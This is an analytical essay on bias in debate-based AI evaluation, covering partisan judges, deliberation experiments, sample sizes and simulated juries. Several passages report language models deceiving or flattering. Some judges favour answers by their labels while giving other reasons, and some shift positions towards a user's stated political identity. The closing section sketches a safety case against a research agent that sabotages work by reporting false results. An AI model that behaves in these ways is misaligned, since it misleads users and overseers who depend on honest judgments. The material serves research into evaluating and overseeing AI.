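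He puts the general problem in terms of identical twins separated at birth. One grows up a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. When they meet, each already knows the other's arguments and has replies to them. Then each realizes that if they had swapped homes, they would almost certainly have swapped religions too. Cohen turns this into an argument with three premises:

1. It is not rational to believe one thing over a rival when you know you lack good reason to prefer it.
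2. You lack such a reason when you cannot justifiably believe that your grounds are better than your rival's.
3. Many people who keep the beliefs they grew up with can see that their grounds are no better than those of people who grew up differently.

It follows that these people's beliefs are irrational. Cohen was not sure the argument was sound, but found it hard to say where it went wrong.

The argument doesn't apply to some inherited beliefs. Someone raised to believe that the earth is round can point to overwhelming evidence, so it doesn't matter that a flat-earth family would have taught them otherwise. In the highway debate, a judge raised to think that blockades delay ambulances can check the dispatch records. A judge raised to put free movement above protest, or protest above free movement, has no such records to check.

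### Does a suspect origin matter?

Boot, in an essay also titled *Paradoxes of Conviction*, argues that Cohen's argument is fallacious. The most obvious reply to Cohen is that the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) describes someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that this belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The trees might still be native to Australia, but the person no longer has any justification for thinking so. A belief's origin can therefore undermine its justification without showing that it is false. The paper examines what follows for AI alignment if natural selection has shaped human values in a similar way.

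The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that people with good reasons for a belief can simply count themselves lucky that their upbringing led them to it. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, objects that this would let people dismiss the news that someone had hypnotized them. In one of Vavova's cases, you take part in an experiment, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and leave convinced that it works. You then learn by email that the experimenters used subliminal cues to make half the participants misread the data, but you aren't told which half. You can't reassure yourself by recalling how convincing the data looked, because it would have looked convincing either way.

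Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason is one that doesn't rest on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. The ever-present possibility of error is not enough. Cohen probably had such a reason. He regarded Oxford and Harvard as equally good places to learn philosophy, and if there is a fact about the analytic/synthetic distinction, a great many graduates of one or the other got it wrong.

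The same principle applies to debate judges. Suppose a judge learns that 80% of their own camp chose side A in the highway debate, compared with 30% of the other camp. If the question has one right answer, the camps' average error is at least 25%, half the gap. A judge with no independent reason to think their own camp more reliable should become less confident. This assumes that the same answer is right for both camps. Dale and Saad note that nobody tries to debunk etiquette by pointing to its origins, because people's attitudes determine what good etiquette is. People's attitudes may also determine the right answer to the highway question.

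Judges can discover one kind of mistake even if the camps share no right answer. Some philosophers hold that two people can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence because they have different standards for weighing it. Vavova points out that even then, people can violate their own standards. If the judge who wanted to jail activists but not truckers cares about consistency and, when pressed, finds no difference that seems to matter, that judge has made an error by their own standards, whatever the other camp thinks. Mirroring the question, as in the test that replaces climate activists with truckers, is a good way to reveal such errors.

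### Can reflection correct itself?

Defenders of wide equilibrium also reply that the method lets people question the judgments they started with. A judge who reads about partisan bias can treat the research as one more theory to consider and start to distrust some of their original judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defends the method this way when discussing order and framing effects, which arise when people's answers depend on the sequence or wording of the cases they consider. It says that people can compensate for such effects once they know about them.

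In practice, reflection may not remove bias. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) tested professional philosophers on moral dilemmas and found that the order and framing of the cases affected their judgments. Neither reflection nor expertise on the topics reduced these effects. This should worry anyone who hopes that reflection will remove partisan bias, since the philosophers had no loyalty to any particular order and most would have agreed that order should not matter. But a few moments of extra thought in a survey fall far short of wide reflective equilibrium, so the result counts more against quick reflection than against the ideal.

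Reflection can also be circular. Suppose a judge dislikes blockades, adopts the principle that public order comes first, and supports this with a theory that societies fall apart when they tolerate disruption. If the judge believes the theory only because of the dislike of blockades, the theory adds no support for the principle, however well everything fits together. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, therefore required background theories to draw on judgments other than the ones that the principle already fits. Similarly, a debate judge's second verdict can check the first only to the extent that it draws on something new, such as a fact the judge didn't know or an objection from the other camp.

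The last reply is that every standard starts from some judgments. Researchers could screen out bad ones in advance only with a criterion for recognizing them, and the camps could disagree about that too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares a person who begins with unreasonable moral views to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism, who might follow scientific procedure and still reach unreasonable findings, for which few people would blame the procedure. This is a good defence of reflective equilibrium as a way of justifying moral beliefs, but it doesn't help a researcher who hoped to use the method as a check on identity, because that requires a standard whose starting points do not depend on identity. If the reply is right, such a standard may not exist.

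### A gap that survives reflection

Suppose 100 judges from each of two camps read the same transcript of the highway debate, in which side A argues for the bill. Each judge gives one verdict straight away and another after two weeks of reading and discussion.

| | Chose side A at once | Chose side A after reflection |
|---|---|---|
| First camp | 80% | 78% |
| Second camp | 30% | 32% |
| Gap between camps | 50 points | 46 points |

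The quick rates are within two points of the reflective ones in both camps, but changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. In the first camp, as few as 2 judges could have changed their minds, or as many as 42 if all 20 opponents of the bill came to support it and 22 supporters came to oppose it. In the second camp, the number could be anywhere from 2 to 62.

In the best case, only two judges in each camp changed their minds, so the quick verdicts are 98% accurate when measured against the reflective standard. Yet the camps are still 46 points apart, and the table does not show why. Perhaps the camps care about different things, and the rates would be 78% and 32% even if nobody felt any loyalty to a party. Or their values may be much the same, so that 55% of each camp would choose side A without partisan loyalty, which adds 23 points in one camp and subtracts 23 in the other.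 Bias in only one camp could also account for the whole gap. Recruiting 10,000 judges would measure the gap more precisely, but it would not make any of these explanations more likely than the others.

If the question has a single right answer, the reflective verdicts are wrong at least 23% of the time, averaged over the two camps. Quick verdicts that match the reflective ones 98% of the time therefore repeat most of those errors.

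The researcher might try to avoid this problem by treating the majority verdict after reflection as the correct answer. With equal numbers from each camp, 55% of the judges choose side A both before and after reflection, so the bill wins. But that result depends on each camp's share of the panel. If the first camp supplies 45% of the judges, about 53% of the panel supports the bill after reflection. If it supplies 35%, only about 48% does. The majority changes sides when the first camp's share is a little over 39%. A researcher who treats the majority verdict as correct has therefore partly chosen the answer by choosing the judges.

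Changing the senator's party label and asking the judges to reflect again would not settle whether party loyalty biased their verdicts. The verdicts might change because the label is useful information, and they might stay the same despite bias, because loyalty can also work through opinions the judges absorbed from their parties years earlier.

### Thinking harder alone

In the worked example, reflection leaves the camps roughly where they were. It could instead drive them further apart, if people use the extra time to find better arguments for their own side. Research on cultural cognition, which McKenna discusses in *Irrelevant Cultural Influences on Belief*, suggests that people fit their assessment of politically charged science to their existing political beliefs.

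The best-known evidence that reasoning ability makes this worse is an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues on what they called motivated numeracy. They showed about 1,100 Americans a small table of results that was easy to misread. They told some participants that the table showed how a skin cream affected a rash, and others that it showed how a ban on carrying concealed handguns affected crime. They also switched the column headings for some participants, so the same numbers could support either conclusion. People who were good with numbers did much better on the skin cream. On the gun ban, their skill helped them mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate Republicans and Democrats were further apart than the least numerate.

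If that were a general pattern, a reflective standard might be more partisan than the quick verdicts it was supposed to check. Replications have been mixed, however. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans, so we should not assume that better reasoners are more partisan. But this result does not show that reasoning skill reduces partisanship. Tappin and McKay's experiments, in which encouragement to think harder did not measurably weaken the influence of party labels, give little reason to expect that it does.

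### Deliberation in like-minded and mixed groups

What people conclude after reflecting together depends heavily on who is in the group. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie showed how this can go wrong in an experiment with about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Participants first recorded their opinions privately on a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They then discussed these issues in small groups with others from their own city, tried to agree on an answer, and privately recorded their opinions again. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, and opinions within the groups became more alike. The participants had spent more time on the questions and heard more arguments, as a reflective standard requires, but most of the arguments came from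 their own side.

America in One Room, a much larger experiment held in Dallas in September 2019, had almost the opposite result. The organizers brought together more than 500 registered voters from around the country for a long weekend and randomly assigned them to moderated groups of about 13, which stayed together throughout (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*). The voters read briefings checked by experts with opposing views and questioned panels of experts in sessions for the whole sample. Nobody asked them to reach a consensus, and they gave their final opinions in confidential questionnaires.

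The questionnaires covered 47 policy proposals, each rated from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The researchers classed 26 of these as extremely polarized because at least 15% of Republicans had started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Democrats at the other, with most of each party on the same side as its extremists. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the party averages had moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 by the end of the weekend. Some changes were as large as 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the toughest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution.

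The weekend itself probably brought the parties closer. Some convergence might have happened anyway, because the researchers picked the most polarized proposals and extreme answers tend to be less extreme the second time people give them. But a control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending, and their views hardly changed.

It's less clear that the parties had reached a standard that would last. The researchers combined each participant's answers on the 26 polarized proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The averages for all participants were as follows:

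| Issue | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

Participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left on everything else, so the weekend did not simply push people towards one party. Ten months later, they had reversed about 70% of their shift on immigration and about 85% of their shifts on foreign policy and the economy. Health care was the exception. When Fishkin and colleagues compared participants with the control group, the long-term effects on policy views appeared to disappear overall.

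Fishkin and colleagues argue that this does not matter for public consultation, whose purpose is to learn what people think while the competing arguments are fresh. That is reasonable for a consultation, but a researcher who wants a reflective standard has to decide which answer counts. By July 2020, the participants had had more time and, with a presidential campaign under way, more information. They had also gone back to their usual friends and news sources. If reflection just means more time, information and argument, the July answers are arguably the more reflective ones. Preferring the September answers means holding that balanced argument in mixed company is worth more than ten months of ordinary life. That is a plausible view about how people ought to form opinions, but the data do not establish it.

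The definition of depolarization matters too. The 2021 article by Fishkin and colleagues also counts a proposal as depolarized if both parties end up on the same side of the scale, even if they are further apart. If Republicans moved from 3 to 5.5 on the highway bill and Democrats moved from 7 to 9.8, the gap would grow from 4 points to 4.3, but both parties would favour the bill on average. A researcher who measured strength of support would then find a larger identity effect than before, but one who asked only for a verdict would probably find a smaller one.

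The comparison with Dallas is also weak for AI debate because a debate judge usually reads a transcript alone. Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier events of this kind where researchers separated the components, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. The COVID-19 debates did change many judges' minds, but on factual claims, and the judges could question the debaters. Giving the highway judges a longer transcript might therefore lead to verdicts quite unlike those they would reach after a weekend of talking to one another.

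### Making the standard less partisan

Mixed groups may well reduce partisan division and like-minded groups increase it, but the Colorado and Dallas experiments don't establish this because they also differed in length, moderation, briefing materials and whether the groups had to look for agreement. A researcher could isolate the effect of group composition by randomly assigning judges from each camp to mixed or like-minded groups and keeping everything else the same.

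Suppose the judges in the worked example, who started at 80% and 30%, ended at 62% and 50% after reflecting in mixed groups but at 90% and 15% after reflecting in like-minded ones. The original 50-point gap would look far too partisan compared with the 12-point gap from the mixed groups, but rather moderate compared with the 75-point gap from the like-minded ones. "The verdict after reflection" would therefore not be a single standard until the researcher specified the kind of group. Reporting both results would at least show how much depends on that choice.

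Several features of the Dallas experiment are worth copying. Confidential answers make it less likely that people are merely going along with the group, and without pressure for consensus, a minority has less reason to pretend it has been persuaded. Having opponents vet the briefings makes it harder for either camp to tilt them. But these features don't remove identity from the standard, because someone still has to decide what counts as balance. In Dallas, the proposals were those that presidential candidates or other policymakers were actively discussing, so a position that neither party holds could easily go unheard. A balanced briefing can also contain a blind spot that both parties share.

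Researchers can also vary the order of the arguments at random. If judges who hear the case for the bill first are still 15 points more likely to support it after two weeks, the reflective standard depends partly on an arbitrary choice of order. Researchers can also ask whether the camps began with different judgments, revised them differently, or considered different principles, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon recommends for people who reach conflicting equilibria. If the Democrats never heard the evidence on ambulance delays, the researcher can present it and ask again. If both camps heard everything and disagree about how much disruption is tolerable, further reflection is unlikely to help.

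Another approach is to keep only the verdicts on which the camps agree. In his later work, Rawls hoped that people with very different moral outlooks could endorse the same political principles, each for their own reasons, and called this an overlapping consensus. Suppose the majorities of both camps reach the same reflective verdict in 70 debates out of 100. Those 70 verdicts could serve as a provisional answer key that neither camp had set alone. But they would come from the debates on which partisan loyalty divides people least. Quick verdicts that mostly matched that key might still be thoroughly partisan in the other 30 debates, which would almost certainly include the highway debate.

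When people still disagree about a question, Irving and Askell propose that an AI system either choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right or leave the question to further human deliberation. They think inaction is usually a safe fallback. In the highway case, the system might recommend keeping a lane open for ambulances, which both sides could accept. But if it recommends waiting, blocking the highway stays legal in the meantime, which is what the bill's opponents wanted.

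## Small panels of human judges and large panels of simulated ones

Researchers never see a camp's true verdict rate. They see only the verdicts of the judges they recruited, and with few judges the two can be far apart. Suppose a researcher recruits n Republicans and n Democrats for the highway debate, each judge gives one independent verdict, and each camp supports the bill about half the time. The gap between the camps' observed rates then has a standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, of

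SE = √(2p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the rate of support. With p at 0.5, this is √(0.5 / n).

The COVID-19 experiment had 34 judges in each camp, so the usual 95% margin (1.96 standard errors) on the difference between the camps is about 24 points. If 21 of the 34 Republicans and 13 of the 34 Democrats supported the bill, the 23.5-point gap would fall just inside that margin.

To be detected reliably, the true gap must be larger than the margin, because chance will often make the observed gap smaller than the true one. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 plus 0.84), which is 34 points with 34 judges per camp. With 200 per camp, the margin falls to about 10 points, and a study can reliably detect a gap of 14.

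Smaller gaps usually go undetected. If Republicans really are 10 points more likely to support the bill, an experiment with 34 judges per camp has only about a 13% chance of finding a significant gap. Any significant gap it does find will overestimate the real one, since a gap has to reach 24 points to be significant in a sample of that size.

### How many judges a pass requires

Equivalence testing is the standard way to show that a gap is small, and it reverses the usual burden of proof. The researcher starts by assuming that the true gap is at least as large as the margin set in advance, δ. The panel passes only if the data contradict this assumption in both directions, which happens when

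|observed gap| + 1.645 × SE < δ.

This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −δ and δ. A panel whose true gap equals the margin then has at most a 5% chance of passing.

With 34 judges per camp, 1.645 standard errors is about 20 points. Such a panel would fail a test with a five-point margin even if the two camps voted identically. For a panel with no true gap to have an 80% chance of passing, each camp needs

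n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.28)² / δ²

judges. With a margin of five points, that is about 1,700 per camp.

| Judges per camp | 95% margin on the gap | True gap found 80% of the time | Smallest δ that a panel with no gap passes 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 24 points | 34 points | 35 points |
| 200 | 10 points | 14 points | 15 points |
| 500 | 6 points | 9 points | 9 points |
| 1,700 | 3 points | 5 points | 5 points |

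These figures are for support rates near 50%, which require the most judges. If both camps supported the bill 80% of the time, about 1,100 judges per camp would be enough. The figures also assume that the true gap is exactly zero, which is optimistic. If the gap were two points, well inside the margin, a panel with 1,700 judges per camp would pass only about half the time, and it would need about 3,400 per camp to pass 80% of the time.

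A label experiment needs more judges still. Suppose that calling the senator a Democrat raises support for the bill by six points among Democrats and lowers it by six among Republicans. The label's average effect is zero, so the researcher has to look at the interaction, meaning the difference between the label's effects in the two camps, which here is 12 points. Estimating it takes four groups, or cells, because judges from each camp see one label or the other. All four cells contribute chance variation, so with n judges per cell

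SE = √(4p(1 − p) / n),

and the number needed for a pass is

n = 4p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.28)² / δ².

A five-point margin requires about 3,400 judges per cell, or 13,700 in total. A 10-point margin, which allows the label to move each camp five points in opposite directions, would require about 860 per cell.

An AI company could afford this many judges. Liu and colleagues paid their judges a base rate of $4.50 each, and at that rate 13,700 judges would cost about $62,000, though they would test only one cue in one transcript.

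Conventional ways of choosing a sample size can make far smaller experiments look adequate. When Carro and colleagues planned their 2026 study, they calculated that 20 people per cell would give an 80% chance of detecting a "medium" interaction between the type of debate and the judges' prior beliefs. The calculation is standard, and they were not trying to demonstrate equivalence. But in a two-by-two label experiment with yes-or-no verdicts, a medium effect on the same scale would be an interaction of 50 points, with the label moving Republicans 25 points one way and Democrats 25 points the other. An experiment designed to find effects of that size could easily miss a smaller one that mattered.

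### What published estimates leave open

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* suggests that debate may equalize the performance of mainstream and skeptical judges. Mainstream judges had 0.70 times the skeptical judges' odds of a correct verdict after hearing a single adviser, and 1.10 times their odds after a debate. The suggestion depends on this change in the odds ratio. In the study's combined model, switching from a single adviser to a debate multiplied the ratio by 1.55 (95% interval 0.87 to 2.74, p = 0.13).

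A value of 1 would mean that the format made no difference to how the camps compared. For a mainstream judge who would have an even chance of being right if there were no interaction, multiplying the odds by 0.87, the low end of the interval, would lower that chance to 47%, and multiplying them by 2.74, the high end, would raise it to 73%. The data are therefore compatible both with no interaction and with one large enough to decide which format a developer should use.

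The four rhetorical devices in Liu and colleagues' detective stories pose a similar problem. The separate estimates are much less certain than the combined shift of 8.6 points:

| Device | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Early framing | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Logical fallacy | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

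Every interval includes both zero and shifts of more than 17 points, so the results don't show that the devices are harmless. All four estimates are also in the same direction, which is easy to miss when the results are read separately. The study found no evidence that the devices differ from one another (p = .956), but with intervals this wide it could have detected only very large differences.

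The researchers had planned for about 80 judges per device, plus 80 who read ordinary debates. An experiment of that size on a single party label would probably be just as inconclusive. Combining several identity cues into one estimate would help, as it did with the devices, but the researcher would know less about which cue caused any effect.

### Many verdicts from few judges or few debates

Researchers can collect more verdicts without recruiting more people by asking each judge to decide several debates. The COVID-19 judges completed an average of 8.8 debates each. But two verdicts from the same person carry less information than verdicts from two people, because someone who is harsh on protesters in one debate will probably be harsh in the next. If N verdicts come from judges who each gave m of them, and any two verdicts from one judge have a correlation of ρ, their value in independent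 verdicts is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose 34 Republicans each judge nine debates, and verdicts from the same judge have a correlation of 0.2. Their 306 verdicts then provide about as much information as 118 independent ones. Even if each person judged many more debates, that number could never exceed 34 / 0.2, or 170.

Repetition is more useful when each judge gives both of the verdicts being compared. If every judge saw the bill under both party labels, and the two verdicts had a correlation of 0.6, the number of judges needed for the interaction would fall from 13,700 to about 2,700. But a judge who reads the same transcript twice may notice that only the party has changed and work out what the experiment is about. Using two different transcripts with the labels assigned at random would make this less obvious, but it would lower the correlation, so the experiment would need more judges.

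Too few debates can be as serious a problem as too few judges. Liu and colleagues report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second (p < .001). But that side always spoke first in two of the four stories and always second in the other two. The difference could come from speaking order, or one pair of stories may have been easier. Recruiting more judges than the 369 who gave verdicts would not have separated the two explanations.

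The COVID-19 experiment used 121 claims, which is much better. Its statistical models include a term for each judge, to account for repeated verdicts from the same judge, but no term for each claim. If some claims favour one camp more than others do, the published intervals are probably too narrow when applied to new claims.

Even with 13,700 judges, the highway researcher could estimate the label's effect in only one debate. Suppose the effect varies across debates on protest with a standard deviation of 10 points. With four debates, the average effect would have a standard error of five points even with unlimited judges. The researcher would need about 35 debates to pass the test with a five-point margin 80% of the time.

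### Judges who make the same mistakes

A similar calculation applies to a panel that votes on one debate. If its n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges, in the sense that the average of their votes varies by chance as much as the average of that many independent votes would. Seven judges whose errors correlate at 0.3 are worth 2.5. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1 / 0.3, or 3.3.

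Panels of AI judges often do worse. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39, which made its nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, 21 configurations of AI judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, although the panel still did better than any single member. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and the paper shows that counting all their votes as independent can change a study's statistical conclusion.

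Using different models helps only a little. The average correlation in *SynthAVE* was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 on one benchmark when every juror was the same model, and found that mixed juries also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

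These measurements are of AI judges, and human panels may be more varied. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, proposes having juries of people judge AI debates as a partial remedy for judges' systematic errors. Juries help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but people can also share a bias, and combining their verdicts can amplify it.

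If seven judges each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of one another, their majority will be right 71% of the time. If a debater finds a misconception they all share, and this lowers each judge's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only 29% of the time. With 101 judges, that falls to about 2%. An identity-sensitivity test would miss this if both camps shared the misconception equally.

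Carro and colleagues tested panels of human judges and panels of simulated ones. After the debate, a simple majority vote of the human judges was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time. Individual judges in the same data were right about 61% of the time, so most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. Letting people discuss the debate before answering again did not improve accuracy.

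Among AI judges, increasing the panel from three to seven members did not significantly improve accuracy under any method. When all members were the same model, discussion tended to favour the wrong side. In three-member panels, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Panels that mixed models and demographic personas reversed this pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experiment varied models and personas together, so it can't show which was responsible.

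### Simulated judges in place of people

A researcher who can't recruit 13,700 people could use a language model to simulate them. How well this works depends on how closely the model's verdicts match those of the people it simulates.

Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, gender, education, type of home area, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each of their human judges, then had it judge the same claims after the same debates. The model agreed with the corresponding person 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% when it had no description of the person. Among skeptical judges, adding the description lowered agreement from 70.4% to 64.8%. The description did help when the judge had heard a single adviser, raising overall agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

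Much of the agreement after debate could have arisen without the persona judges imitating people. The people were right in 70.1% of debates and the persona judges in up to 78.5%. Two judges with those accuracies would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated, because both are usually right. The paper presents the persona judges' higher accuracy as a reason to consider them for supervising AI systems. That may be sensible, but a simulation that makes fewer mistakes than people do is a poor guide to how people would vote.

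The 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues show what could go wrong if a researcher relied on simulated judges alone. Debate made their human judges substantially more accurate. But when they instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the true or the false general belief, debate barely changed its overall accuracy, which went from 52.3% to 50.8%. It also moved the two groups of simulated judges further apart. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among those assigned the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those assigned the false one.

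Debate affected other models differently. With the same kind of instruction, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%, and accuracy among its judges with the false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. GPT-5.2's overall accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy among its judges with the false belief fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. A researcher's prediction about people would therefore have depended on which model simulated them. Although the team collected more than 75,000 model verdicts and 507 human ones, only the human verdicts could show how debate affects human judges.

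Part of the difference may come from the instructions. The researchers told the models to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, an instruction that a person who actually holds a false belief doesn't get. They also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, and they acknowledge that a model might treat the two instructions as conflicting.

### Identity effects among simulated jurors

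In the largest of these studies of simulated people, *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 language models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, producing 432,000 decisions. Each juror had a written profile and an ideology score from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal). Wu varied the defendant's background while keeping the alleged events and the evidence the same, and compared verdicts with and without a statement from the defendant.

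Conservative jurors gave harsher verdicts than neutral ones, and liberal jurors were the most lenient. In most models, jurors also became more lenient after hearing the defendant speak when the defendant's background suited their ideology. Wu concludes that the simulated jurors echo many findings about human juries.

The study has much less evidence from humans. Wu asked 12 people to judge 25 of the cases. Nearly all of the 12 described themselves as close to the political centre, so their views varied too little to estimate the effect of ideology. Wu also dropped the match between juror and defendant from the human analysis. Wu adds that people easily overlook a defendant's background in a written survey, while the models take it into account. If so, the simulation may exaggerate the identity effect that a debate researcher would be looking for.

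The models also differed on whether the defendant's statement helped. On a severity scale from 0 to 15, the statement lowered the average verdict by 0.55 with Gemini 3 Flash and raised it by 0.59 with Qwen3. In the 25 cases with human verdicts, it made people harsher by 0.29, which is between those two figures. Averaging 20 models might therefore have come close to the human figure here, but nobody could have known that without asking people.

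The large number of decisions also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All 432,000 came from 12 juror profiles, and only three or four of those can have been strongly conservative. Deciding 500 cases as the same imaginary conservative does not make a model representative of conservatives in general.

### Testing AI judges for their own sake

None of this matters if a developer intends to use an AI judge, as in Kenton and colleagues' training experiment. The developer then wants to know about that judge's own verdicts, and thousands of repetitions are direct evidence of how that model behaves with that prompt.

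In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) show why such tests are worthwhile. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two labelled answers or stories. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled "2025" and the second "1950", but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. Swapping labels that attributed one answer to an expert and the other to an unknown source shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 percentage points.

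The models also had to give a reason for each choice. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned a label. A developer who checked for bias by reading these explanations would have missed the effect that swapping the labels revealed.

Marioriyad and colleagues argue that a faithful judge would ignore both kinds of label. Their argument is more convincing for the short stories than for the factual answers, since an explanation written in 1950 could well be out of date. GPT-4o responded more strongly to the dates on factual answers (30 points) than on stories (16 points). The labels were not political, so the study does not show how either model would respond to a senator's party.

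Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, used political identities, but assigned them to the person asking for an opinion, not to anyone in a debate. They gave 13 models a short news item with evidence for both sides of a policy question. In some versions they described the user as one of nine political types, such as "Committed Conservatives". In others they added only an opinion, or both an identity and an opinion.

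The identity alone moved all 13 models towards the position they associated with it. On a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), the difference between the effects of right-wing and left-wing identities ranged from 4.0 points for Mistral Small to 15.8 for Kimi K2.5. Models that responded strongly to identities tended to respond weakly to stated opinions (a rank correlation of −0.76). Kimi K2.5 moved away from the opinions users expressed, so an audit that tested only stated opinions would have missed its sensitivity to identity.

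Their experiment also raises a problem for simulated panels. The researchers gave five of the models political personas of their own. The persona considerably changed where a model's answers fell on the scale, but barely changed how far the user's identity or opinion could move them. If this carries over to judging, a simulated Republican and a simulated Democrat may start from different positions but both respond to a new label as the underlying model does. A simulated panel would then be least reliable for measuring the interaction between camp and label, the effect that takes the most people to measure.

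AI judges scored the answers in that study too. In a check on 100 responses, their scores had a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings, so they accounted for less than half of the variation in the human ratings.

One result is encouraging for AI judges. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small models six personas, such as a strict judge and a lenient one, and found that the accuracy of the best judges varied by no more than 0.55%. But none of the personas was political, and the judges were given the correct answer, which the judges of the highway debate would not have.

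### More verdicts, the same mismatch

Simulated judges can still make human experiments cheaper by suggesting what to test. A researcher could try 200 changes to the highway transcript on a simulated panel, then show people the few that moved its verdicts most. Liu and colleagues similarly used six AI judges to select their altered debates, and the selected debates did influence people. The researchers did not show people the rejected versions, so we can't tell how many effective ones the AI judges missed. This kind of screening would miss any cue that affects people but not models.

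Simulated verdicts are much less useful for establishing that a human panel passes. Let b be the mismatch, the difference between the identity effect in the simulated panel and the effect among people. The typical error from using one to estimate the other is

√(b² + SE²),

and collecting more simulated verdicts reduces only the second term. Suppose the true gap between Republican and Democratic judges is 4 points, but the model exaggerates it to 12, so b is 8. With 200 simulated judges per camp, the typical error is 9.4 points. With 20,000 per camp it is still 8.0, and the 95% interval has narrowed to between 11 and 13 points, nowhere near the truth. Asking 200 real people per camp would give a typical error of 5 points.

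The researcher can't subtract b without measuring it, which requires people. Showing that a simulated panel's gap on the highway bill is within five points of the human panel's takes about 1,700 people per camp, as many as testing the human panel directly. Checking the simulation on some debates and trusting it on others would save money, but only if the mismatch is similar across debates. The varied results from different models give little reason to assume that.

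A safer method is to correct the simulated verdicts with a smaller sample of human ones. How far this reduces the number of people needed depends on how well the model predicts individual verdicts. If a model agreed with each person 66.1% of the time, as in the COVID-19 debates, and both chose each side about equally often, their verdicts would correlate at about 0.32. Unlimited simulated verdicts would then reduce the number of people needed by the square of that correlation, or about 10%, from roughly 1,700 per camp to 1,500.

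## What passing the tests would add to a safety argument

Suppose a researcher recruits enough people, and the highway panel passes an identity-sensitivity test with a five-point margin for the senator's party. The developer of the debating system may want to cite the result in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones until each rests on something people can examine, such as a proof or an experiment. It should also list whatever could undermine that evidence. Several AI companies have committed to producing safety cases, or documents like them, for future systems.

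### A safety case built on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Because the company has trained the agent through debate, it can try to defend four claims:

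1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could win more often by changing strategy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The last claim depends on how many mistakes the agent makes. Suppose sabotage would take 30 bad actions, and the agent takes 1,000 actions between resets. At an error rate of 1%, we should expect about 10 mistakes, too few for sabotage even if each did as much harm as possible. At 5%, we should expect about 50, which could be enough for sabotage, so the argument fails.

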